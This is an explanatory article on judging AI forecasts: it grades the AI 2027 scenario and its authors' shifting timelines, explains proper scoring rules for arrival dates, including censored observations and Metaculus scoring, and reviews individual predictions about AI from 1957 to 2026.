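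The rescaled date also depends on which milestone the project uses. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project places this milestone at the start of 2027 in the scenario and calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would delay it to mid-2027. The superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, arrives in March 2027 in the scenario, and the same formula moves it to November 2027.

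The worst error was on public concern about AI, which had not increased in the survey the authors chose. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that this impression was biased, since people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. The authors agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey over this impression.

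They also said they perhaps should have left the category out, because public awareness does not change how fast AI improves. The reader accepted this. Dropping the category would have made the scenario look more accurate on timing and, as they acknowledged, shortened the timelines they get from this method. The argument is sound, but they made it after seeing the result.

The scenario's section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The authors thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. They also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were as secure as OpenBrain was supposed to be by then.

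### METR's estimate in November

Much better evidence about uplift became available in November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

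Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's main measurement was a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, which also gives a speed-up of about 1.7. The scenario does not reach that speed-up until five months later. Three months earlier, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

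The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the measured rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the measured rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If 80% of that smaller acceleration came from AI, the speed-up would be about 1.3, which might erase the five-month lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

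Other people found the report persuasive. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version of the report. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her article, so her agreement with them is not fully independent.

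The new assessment is hard to reconcile with the one in August. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world in mid-August 2026 had reached the scenario's April 2026, about four months behind schedule. In November it was supposedly at the scenario's April 2027, five months ahead. For both to be right, the world would have had to go through a year of the scenario in less than three months.

The two verdicts differ because they measure different things. The August figure averaged quantities such as revenue, uplift and public concern, while the November one used only the speed-up from AI. For that speed-up, the forecasters replaced their own low estimate with METR's higher one. The speed-up matters most for the takeoff, because faster AI research drives it. But anyone who reports a single pace for the scenario should say which quantities went into it.

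### How the authors' own forecasts moved

In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group listed its past medians for AGI. The table combines these with the medians for an Automated Coder in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
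|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his dates later because progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved his later because of corrections to the group's model, METR's trial with programmers and early results from a new model. Several newspapers then exaggerated the change by comparing the scenario's modal year with the new model's output. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved by about two and a half years.

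The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026, partly because the length of tasks that AI could do was growing faster. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. Lowering this requirement brings the forecast date forward even if AI improves no faster. By August, the two medians for an Automated Coder were November 2027 and January 2030.

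The November forecasts concern a stronger milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In the November update, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

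The changes since April 2025 are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. FutureSearch moved less, perhaps because its initial forecast was more cautious. In April 2025, its median for a superhuman coder was 2032 because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial priorities and governments to slow progress. A year later, it moved the median to 2031.

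### Criticism of the timelines model

AI 2027 supported its scenario with a model that extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete until AI could automate coding. An outside critic found mistakes in the model in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, paid a $500 reward and agreed to fix most of the mistakes, but said superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility.

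The shape of the trend is a deeper problem. Task length grows exponentially if it doubles at a constant rate, but it becomes infinite on a finite date if each doubling is quicker than the last. Lifland argued on AXRP that this must happen eventually, because AI will one day beat the best humans at tasks of any length. The original model assigned a 45% probability to each of these shapes and 10% to slower growth. Lifland later raised the probability of the accelerating shape to 90%.

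Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings then take 4 ÷ (1 − *r*) months in total, so the length becomes infinite after 40 months if *r* is 0.9, 80 months if *r* is 0.95, and 33 years if *r* is 0.99. Yet the first five doublings take 16.4 months when *r* is 0.9 and 18.1 months when it is 0.95, so past data can hardly distinguish those two curves even though they reach infinity 40 months apart.

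The interviewer, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, asked why the curve should reach infinity in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland replied that he had set the curve mostly by judgement. He thought that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. He said the method's two biggest limitations are that the curve is hard to choose and that people disagree widely about what length of task an automated coder would need to manage.

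The pace of 1.04 on coding tasks is also limited evidence, because a forecast that accelerates sharply can be on schedule for a year and then be far off. On the trajectory that matched the 2025 data, AI would be able to do tasks of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The measured length reached three hours in April. To stay on that trajectory, it would have to double more than five times in the following eight months, or about once every six or seven weeks.

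In August the authors reduced their reliance on task length by adding separate forecasts based on uplift and revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same people had guessed the inputs for each method, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. They acknowledged they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. METR's estimate three months later surprised all of them.

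Lifland had long distrusted the model's output and made his own forecasts later than the model's. In April 2025, his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028. As recently as August, he thought his own date looked better. If the authors' November forecast is correct, both dates were too late, but the model's was closer.

### What the run-up can tell about the takeoff

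As of December 2026, the scenario's most important dates are still ahead. The gradings cover the period before them, when many people who reject the scenario also expected AI to improve at coding and earn much more revenue. A rival forecaster might expect the same growth until 2027 but think automated coding will speed up research only a little, because researchers will still need scarce computing power for their experiments. Revenue of $20 billion instead of $18 billion gives no reason to prefer either view.

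METR's estimate is better evidence because it concerns the point in dispute. A sceptic who expected AI to have little effect on the pace of research should lose some confidence if the speed-up is 1.3 and more if it is 1.7. But a large speed-up from AI assistance does not show that progress will keep accelerating after AI takes over the coding. In February the authors guessed that, even by the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

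## Scoring probabilities spread over arrival dates

A forecaster can avoid the confusion between modes and medians that surrounded *AI 2027* by giving a probability for every possible arrival date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) argue in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that forecasts in general should give probabilities for the possible outcomes. The evaluator then needs a rule for comparing those probabilities with the date the event happened, or with the fact that it hasn't happened yet.

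### What a single date leaves out

Suppose two forecasters both give the start of 2028 as their median date for an event. One spreads the probability evenly from the start of 2026 to the start of 2030. The other puts half the probability before 2028 and spreads the rest over the following fifty years. If the event hasn't happened by the start of 2028, the first forecaster expects it within two years, while the second thinks it could easily take another 25. A planner who heard only the medians would not know that the forecasters disagreed.

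A single date also cannot express the chance that the event never happens. The best date to name depends on how the evaluator will score it. It is the forecaster's mode if only exact hits count, and their median if the evaluator measures the average error in years.

### Three rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of an improper rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who honestly gives a fair die a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72, but could raise that to 0.80 by claiming the chance was 5%.

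Three proper rules are in common use for dates. All three appear here as penalties, so lower is better.

The Brier score suits questions with a deadline, such as whether AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a given year. If *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not, then

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the forecast is *p* and the true probability is *q*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probability.

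The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is −ln(*p*) if the event happened and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. For a date, the evaluator uses the probability density *f*, which is the probability per year at a given moment:

logarithmic score = −ln *f*(*x*), where *x* is the date of the event

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole forecast. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the event happens by date *t*, and let *H*(*t*) be 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. Then

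CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*

The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will it happen by date *t*?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. Matheson and Winkler published this score in 1976, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

The CRPS is in years because it adds up squared differences in probability, which have no unit, over time. If a forecaster names a single date, *F* jumps from 0 to 1 on that date. *F* and *H* then differ by 1 between the named date and the actual date and are equal at all other times, so the CRPS equals the absolute timing error. An evaluator can therefore compare a forecaster who names one year with one who gives a full distribution.

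### A near miss under each rule

In an invented example, forecaster A spreads probability evenly from the start of 2026 to the start of 2030, and forecaster B spreads it evenly from the start of 2026 to the start of 2046. The event happens at the start of 2031, a year after A's last possible date.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, "by the start of 2028" | 0.25 | 0.01 |
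| Brier score, "by the start of 2030" | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Brier score, "by the start of 2032" | 0 | 0.49 |
| Brier score, "by the start of 2036" | 0 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | Infinite | 3.00 |
| CRPS | 2.33 years | 2.92 years |

With *t* measured in years from the start of 2026, the CRPS calculation is:

- A, 2026 to 2030: the integral of (*t*/4)² is 1.33.
- A, 2030 to 2031: A was certain that the event had already happened, which adds 1.00.
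- B, 2026 to 2031: the integral of (*t*/20)² is 0.10.
- B, 2031 to 2046: the integral of (1 − *t*/20)² is 2.81.

A scores better on CRPS because A's probabilities were close to the actual date, while B put three-quarters of the probability on later dates, some of them much later. A's logarithmic score is infinitely bad because A gave the actual date no probability, and it would be just as bad if A had missed by fifty years instead of one. Whether a near miss earns any credit therefore depends on the scoring rule.

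A could have avoided an infinite penalty by spreading 1% of the probability evenly from 2030 to 2046. A's logarithmic score would then be 7.38, still far worse than B's. The same change would lower A's CRPS only from 2.33 to 2.29 years.

A's win on CRPS also depends on when the event happened and how the evaluator compares waiting times. If the event had come after late May 2031, B would have won. B also wins if the evaluator compares waiting times as ratios by applying the CRPS to the logarithm of the wait, which gives A 0.72 and B 0.39. Transforming the time scale this way never changes the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores.

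### Choosing a rule

Supporters of the logarithmic score think a near miss should earn nothing. As Gneiting and Raftery recount, the statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gave to a small interval around the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that take distance into account.

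By Bayes' rule, the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is also the logarithm of the factor by which an observer should multiply the odds favoring one over the other. This is a strong reason to use the logarithmic score when deciding whose view of AI to trust.

Another reason to use the logarithmic score is that it separates small probabilities. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.9801 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. This matters if people using the forecast take precautions whenever the probability passes some threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to those near 0% and 100%. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for someone who would act on a 1% risk of catastrophe.

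The objection to the logarithmic score is that one surprise can dominate a record. Someone who has forecast only five AI milestones could have an infinitely bad average because they gave zero probability to one arrival date, even if the other four forecasts were excellent. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Countdown Regression* that this encourages forecasters to be underconfident. When they used the logarithmic score to train models to predict when patients would die, the models sometimes spread their probabilities too widely to be useful.

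The CRPS avoids this and gives a score in years, which planners can understand. But it handles "never" badly. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event will never happen and it does happen, *F* never rises above 0.9. Each year after the event then adds at least 0.01 to the penalty, which grows without limit unless the evaluator sets an end date.

The Brier score is enough for a planner who needs to know only whether something will happen before a particular deadline. It ignores everything else about the timing. In the table, B scores better for deadlines up to the start of 2030 and A scores better for deadlines after the event, so anyone who picks the deadline once the event has happened can choose which forecast scores better.

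### When the event has not happened yet

At the start of 2029, two years before the event, nobody could have calculated the CRPS of either forecast, because the evaluator would have known only that the arrival date was later than that. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The problem is familiar in survival analysis, the study of how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient dying or a machine failing. It arises there because some patients, for example, are still alive when a study ends.

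The event had not happened by the start of 2029, and this censored observation is still evidence about A and B. A gave a 25% probability to the event not having happened by then, and B gave 85%. The evidence therefore favours B by 85 to 25, or 3.4 to 1. An observer who began with equal confidence in both should now be 77% confident in B.

The censored logarithmic score does the same. If the event has happened, the score is still −ln *f*(*x*). If it has not happened by the cut-off date *c*, the score is −ln(1 − *F*(*c*)), which is 1.39 for A and 0.16 for B. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this score is proper as long as the cut-off carries no hidden information about when the event will happen.

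A forecaster can't gain on average by giving later dates than they believe. B gains a little with every year in which nothing happens, but also risks a larger loss. If the event had come before 2030, the evidence would have favoured A by 5 to 1, because A gave each of those years 25% and B gave each 5%. If B's probabilities are correct, there is a 15% chance of that happening by the start of 2029.

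*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for adapting other proper scores. The evaluator censors the forecast the same way as the observation, treating everything after the cut-off as a single outcome, "not yet". For the CRPS with a fixed cut-off, this means adding up the Brier scores only for deadlines up to *c*. At the start of 2029, A's penalty is 0.56 years and B's is 0.02 years. The cut-off also solves the problem of forecasts that include "never".

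No score can test the part of a forecast that lies beyond the cut-off. Suppose a rival gave the same probabilities as B up to the start of 2029 but put the remaining 85% in the 2090s. The two would have identical scores at the start of 2029, although they disagree by decades. Jonkers and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a study that follows patients for two years can't check five-year predictions without extrapolating.

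### Scores that reward the wrong forecast

Some plausible ways of handling censored cases reward forecasters for saying things they don't believe. Avati and colleagues proposed a version of the CRPS that leaves out the penalty after the cut-off if the event hasn't happened by then, but counts the full penalty if it has. Rindt and colleagues showed that this version is not proper, contrary to the original paper's description. In one of their examples, the true distribution received a penalty of 3.9 and a false one only 1.6.

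B could exploit this version at the start of 2029 by falsely claiming an 85% chance that the event would happen on exactly that date. If nothing happened before then, B's penalty would be the same as for an honest forecast. If the event had come at the start of 2028, the false claim would have reduced B's penalty from 4.87 years to 0.77. B can therefore only gain by claiming to be certain that the event will happen by the cut-off. Under the fixed cut-off version from Jonkers and colleagues, both forecasts would have a penalty of 0.77.

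A more common mistake is to leave out unresolved cases. Suppose an evaluator has asked about 100 AI milestones, each with a 40% chance of arriving within five years of the question. Fifty of the questions are five years old, and 20 of those milestones have arrived. The other 50 are two years old, and 10 of those milestones have arrived. Leaving out the 40 that could still arrive in time gives 30 successes out of 60, or 50%, when the true chance is 40%. The only newer cases still counted are successes, so a forecast of 100% would score best on them.

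In *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, Kvamme and Borgan (2019) found this problem in data on when customers cancelled a music streaming service. A model trained without the censored customers should have overestimated cancellations, yet it got better scores than a standard survival model at long horizons. Kvamme and Borgan recommend scoring a forecast for a given deadline only if the evaluator could have observed the case until that deadline. In the example, the evaluator would use only the 50 older questions, of which 40% succeeded, and would not yet score the ten early arrivals among the newer questions, even though their answers are known.

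Many researchers instead give resolved cases extra weight to represent similar unresolved ones. If an evaluator could follow only half of the cases for long enough, each resolved case counts double. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) calls this a standard approach in survival analysis. The weights depend on an estimate of how likely each case was to remain under observation. Kvamme and Borgan show that the method can fail when other information about a case reveals its cut-off date. An AI question's opening date usually reveals its cut-off date.

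An evaluator should also avoid using a forecaster's own probabilities to fill in missing outcomes. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, developed scores that are proper if the evaluator calculates the weights from the true distribution. Nobody knows that distribution in practice, so an evaluator might be tempted to use the forecast being scored instead. Jonkers and colleagues tested this substitute in simulations with five forecasts, one of which was the true distribution. Under some patterns of censoring, the true distribution scored worst.

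Another popular measure, concordance, depends only on whether events happened in the predicted order. A forecaster who named the right order for ten AI milestones would get full marks even if every predicted date was fifty years too late. Rindt and colleagues constructed a false distribution that scored 0.75 on a version of this measure, while the true distribution scored 0.54.

Even a proper censored score can mislead if the cut-off happens for reasons related to the event. Researchers might stop running a benchmark because AI is close to solving it, or because progress has stalled and they have lost interest. In either case, "not solved when testing stopped" means something different from "not solved by a date chosen in advance".

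### Why early results mislead in both directions

Until an event happens, an evaluator can show only that some forecasts were too early. Suppose 100 people each name a date for the same event, with the dates spread evenly from 2026 to 2046, and the event will happen at the start of 2036. Half the dates are too early and half are too late. At the start of 2031, 25 of the dates have passed, and all 25 were too early. The 50 people who named dates that are too late can't be proved wrong for another five years. Lists of failed AI predictions therefore make forecasters look more optimistic about the speed of progress than they were as a group.

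Date questions that have already resolved give the opposite impression. Suppose B gives the same forecast for 100 milestones, and B's probabilities are exactly right. By the start of 2030, about 20 of the milestones will have arrived, on average at the start of 2028. B's median for each of them was 2036, so B's forecasts will seem to have been eight years too late.

To avoid both errors, the evaluator should set a cut-off date and include every forecast, whether or not the event has happened. B expected 20 of the 100 milestones to arrive by the start of 2030, and 20 did.

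*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) made this correction with real forecasts. Of Metaculus's 41 questions about when an AI event would happen, seven had resolved. Six of the seven events came earlier than forecasters had predicted, and five came before the date by which forecasters had given them only a 25% chance of happening. This looks like strong evidence that forecasters expected slower progress than actually occurred.

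Dillon then checked how many of all 41 events the forecasters had expected by that time:

| Forecast chance of happening by then | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25 to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50 to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

In the last three rows, the forecasts implied between 5.75 and 8.5 events, and four happened. If anything, the forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The evidence is weak, because perhaps one more of the five events in the last row should have counted.

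Questions with deadlines supported the same conclusion. The forecasters expected about 17 of 41 developments to happen by their stated dates, and 11 did. Dillon calculated a 2.5% chance of seeing so few if the forecasts were right and the questions were independent. AI questions often share causes, so the true chance was probably higher. The median deadline was only 77 days away, so this result is weak evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

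Dillon also encountered a practical form of censoring. One question writer with many overdue questions planned to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later. If a website records successes sooner than failures, its resolved questions will make progress look faster than it was.

### How Metaculus scores dates

Metaculus scores date questions with a version of the logarithmic score where higher is better. The forecaster draws a distribution over a range of dates, and the website adds a small amount of probability across the range so nobody can score minus infinity. In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its old points system with two scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with an even spread over the range, and the Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question.

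If the range in the example ran from 2026 to 2046, B's forecast would match the even spread and have a Baseline score of 0. A's score would be about −230, the lowest possible on a date question. Metaculus averages scores over the planned life of the question, counting zero for any time after it resolves. If A's forecast stood unchanged from 2026 and the question was due to close in 2046, A's final score would be a quarter of −230, or about −58.

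Those zeros keep the score proper. Suppose forecasters are predicting whether an event will happen within two years. It has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first year, and if it doesn't happen then, everyone will know that it never will. Without the zeros, the first-year forecast would make up the whole score if the event happened but only half of the score if it didn't, so a forecaster would do best by reporting 33% for the first year instead of 20%. With the zeros, the first-year forecast makes up half of the score in both cases, and reporting 20% is best.

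If the event falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the question like a yes-or-no question, using the total probability the forecaster assigned to dates beyond the limit, as the censored logarithmic score does. The forecaster gets credit for expecting a long wait, but not for saying how long.

Metaculus also considered scores like the CRPS that reward closeness to the actual date. It surveyed its users, who were fairly evenly split. Many thought it counterintuitive that a near miss earned nothing under the logarithmic score, but many also found CRPS-like scores unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks. Metaculus kept the logarithmic score, partly because it is simpler, and chose it over the Brier score because it is more sensitive to very likely and very unlikely events.

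### The record on AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus analysed its own forecasts on 152 resolved AI questions, after a critic described its performance on some of them as near chance. It used the Brier score for 64 yes-or-no questions and the CRPS for 88 questions about a number or date. Metaculus rescaled the range of each number or date question to run from 0 to 1, so that it could compare questions with different units. On a question covering 20 years, a CRPS of 0.1 would correspond to two years.

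| | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Median of users' forecasts | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge (50%, or an even spread) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast gives more influence to users with good records and then makes the result more extreme. This helped on yes-or-no questions but not on the others. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the analysts, wrote in the comments that the weighted forecast did worse than the simple median on the logarithmic score but about the same on CRPS. The main reason was that some median forecasts were already overconfident, and making them more extreme increased the penalty.

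Whether a Brier score of 0.207 is much better than 0.25 depends on how predictable the questions were. Metaculus simulated outcomes as if its probabilities had been exactly right, and the simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The analysis therefore could not show that the forecasts were badly calibrated, but 64 questions were also too few to show that they were well calibrated.

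Prieto found that about 70% of the forecasts in the tournament Open Philanthropy commissioned beat an even spread of probability. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, where higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved questions about numbers or dates. The AI questions may have been harder or attracted less careful forecasts.

Metaculus's analysis left out unresolved questions. This probably matters little for questions about a number on a fixed date, but for questions about an arrival date it selects the events that came early, as Dillon had pointed out two years before. A good average score on resolved arrival-date questions therefore can't show how accurate the forecasts are for milestones not yet reached.

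## Predictions by individuals, from 1957 to 2026

Famous predictions about AI seldom include probabilities. Most give only a deadline, so an evaluator can grade the direction, the date and the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait. A ratio above 1 means the predicted date was too early.

### From Simon and Newell to Vinge

Simon and Newell's chess prediction has a ratio of 4, because ten predicted years became forty. Most other famous predictions of the twentieth century were about machines with general intelligence. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, quotes several of them. Where nobody has met the milestone, the ratio is a minimum:

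| Forecaster | Milestone | Predicted wait | Wait so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer chess champion | 10 years | 40 years (met in 1997) | 4 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines that can do any work a man can do | 20 years | 61 years | At least 3 |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | 35 years | 61 years | At least 1.7 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | A generation, or about 30 years | 59 years | At least 2 |
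| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | Machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 3 to 8 years | 56 years | At least 7 |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | 22 years | 38 years | At least 1.7 |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 30 years | 33 years | At least 1.1 |

Simon's 1965 prediction has clearly not come true, because "any work" includes nursing and plumbing. Minsky's 1970 milestone is harder to judge. The ratio is about 7 if the best models of 2026 have the general intelligence of an average person, and higher if they don't.

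Later forecasts have lower ratios, but that doesn't show that forecasters improved. Vinge's deadline passed only three years ago, so his ratio has had little time to grow. The catalogue also leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't show how often people were wrong.

Some of these forecasters were more cautious than their reputations suggest. Good, a British mathematician, wrote only that such a machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century. The catalogue lists his forecast as falsified, but if he meant 51%, his Brier score is 0.26, barely worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote the 1967 sentence in his own book, but the 1970 quotation comes from an article in *Life* magazine, and he later disputed the quotation.

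All of them were right that machines would become far more capable. This prediction deserves more credit than it would today, because it was controversial at the time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI research was heading for stagnation. Events over the next two decades fitted his view better than Simon's, but by the 2020s Simon's view fitted better.

### Kurzweil's lists for 2009 and 2019

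The inventor Ray Kurzweil published lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He later graded 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the same list, and they found about as many wrong as right. For the 2019 list, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements and judged more than half of them false.

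One of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 was that computers would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, considers that ChatGPT and similar systems went well past such comparisons, though not consistently. If the milestone dates from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Kurzweil's twenty-year forecast took about 24 years, a ratio of 1.2. By this measure, its timing was much better than that of any forecast in the table with a deadline before 2000.

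### Two reviews of the early record

In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third said it was 15 to 25 years away. Forecasters who keep saying "about twenty years" use little information about how fast the field is moving. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and both agreed.

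Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the history for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and about 1973. He added that people commonly exaggerate even that period's hype because they rely on a few famous quotations. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a couple of decades. The table above, which shows what some prominent people said, is therefore a poor guide to what most researchers expected.

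### Hinton and the company leaders

Recent predictions have shorter horizons, so a delay of a few months can be large in proportion:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Predicted wait | What happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI does better than radiologists | 5 years | Not met after 10 years | At least 2 |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About 20 months | Not met after about 30 months | At least 1.5 |
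| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" | Up to 12 months | Mostly limited to coding in 2025 | Unclear |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | Not met in 6 months | More than 1 |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians | 12 months | About 14 months | About 1.2 |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Hinton's prediction as missed because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase is relevant to his career advice, but not to his claim that AI would do better than radiologists, which also missed its 2021 deadline.

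Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made his prediction on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. jessicata, a blogger who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked it false "in the relevant sense". Readers disagreed about what that meant. One thought Amodei had meant the number of lines. jessicata replied that anyone can write a script that produces endless lines, and suggested counting the code that large technology companies actually adopt. Without an agreed measure, nobody can say when AI passed 90%, so the prediction has no exact ratio.

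Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) describes Amodei as making the same six-month prediction in March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026. It summarises the prediction as AI automating software engineering, which is a bigger claim than AI writing 90% of the code, because engineers also decide what to build and check that it works. An evaluator should treat a six-month forecast made on three dates as three forecasts and grade each against its own deadline.

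Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. As with the letter to Bernanke, that wording means the forecast can't be proved wrong. If he meant that agents would become useful across many jobs, he was too early. Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that no other kind of work got an equivalent of the coding agents. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. However, use of AI as an assistant exceeded expectations. According to Todd, most forecasters on his panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

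In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, sees this as the same prediction with a later date. The date moved back 24 months in the 28 months between the two statements, so the predicted wait shrank only from about 20 months to 16. If the new date is right, the ratio of the actual wait to the one Musk first predicted will be about 2.2. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no reply.

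Schmidt, a former head of Google, did much better. He thought it likely that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The following month OpenAI released a large set of new results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) puts the number of papers at 372.

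Overall, Todd finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. He thinks someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. By that estimate, events took one to three times as long as the leaders predicted, compared with 1/17 as long for the researchers who expected AI to take about thirty years to solve an unsolved mathematical problem.

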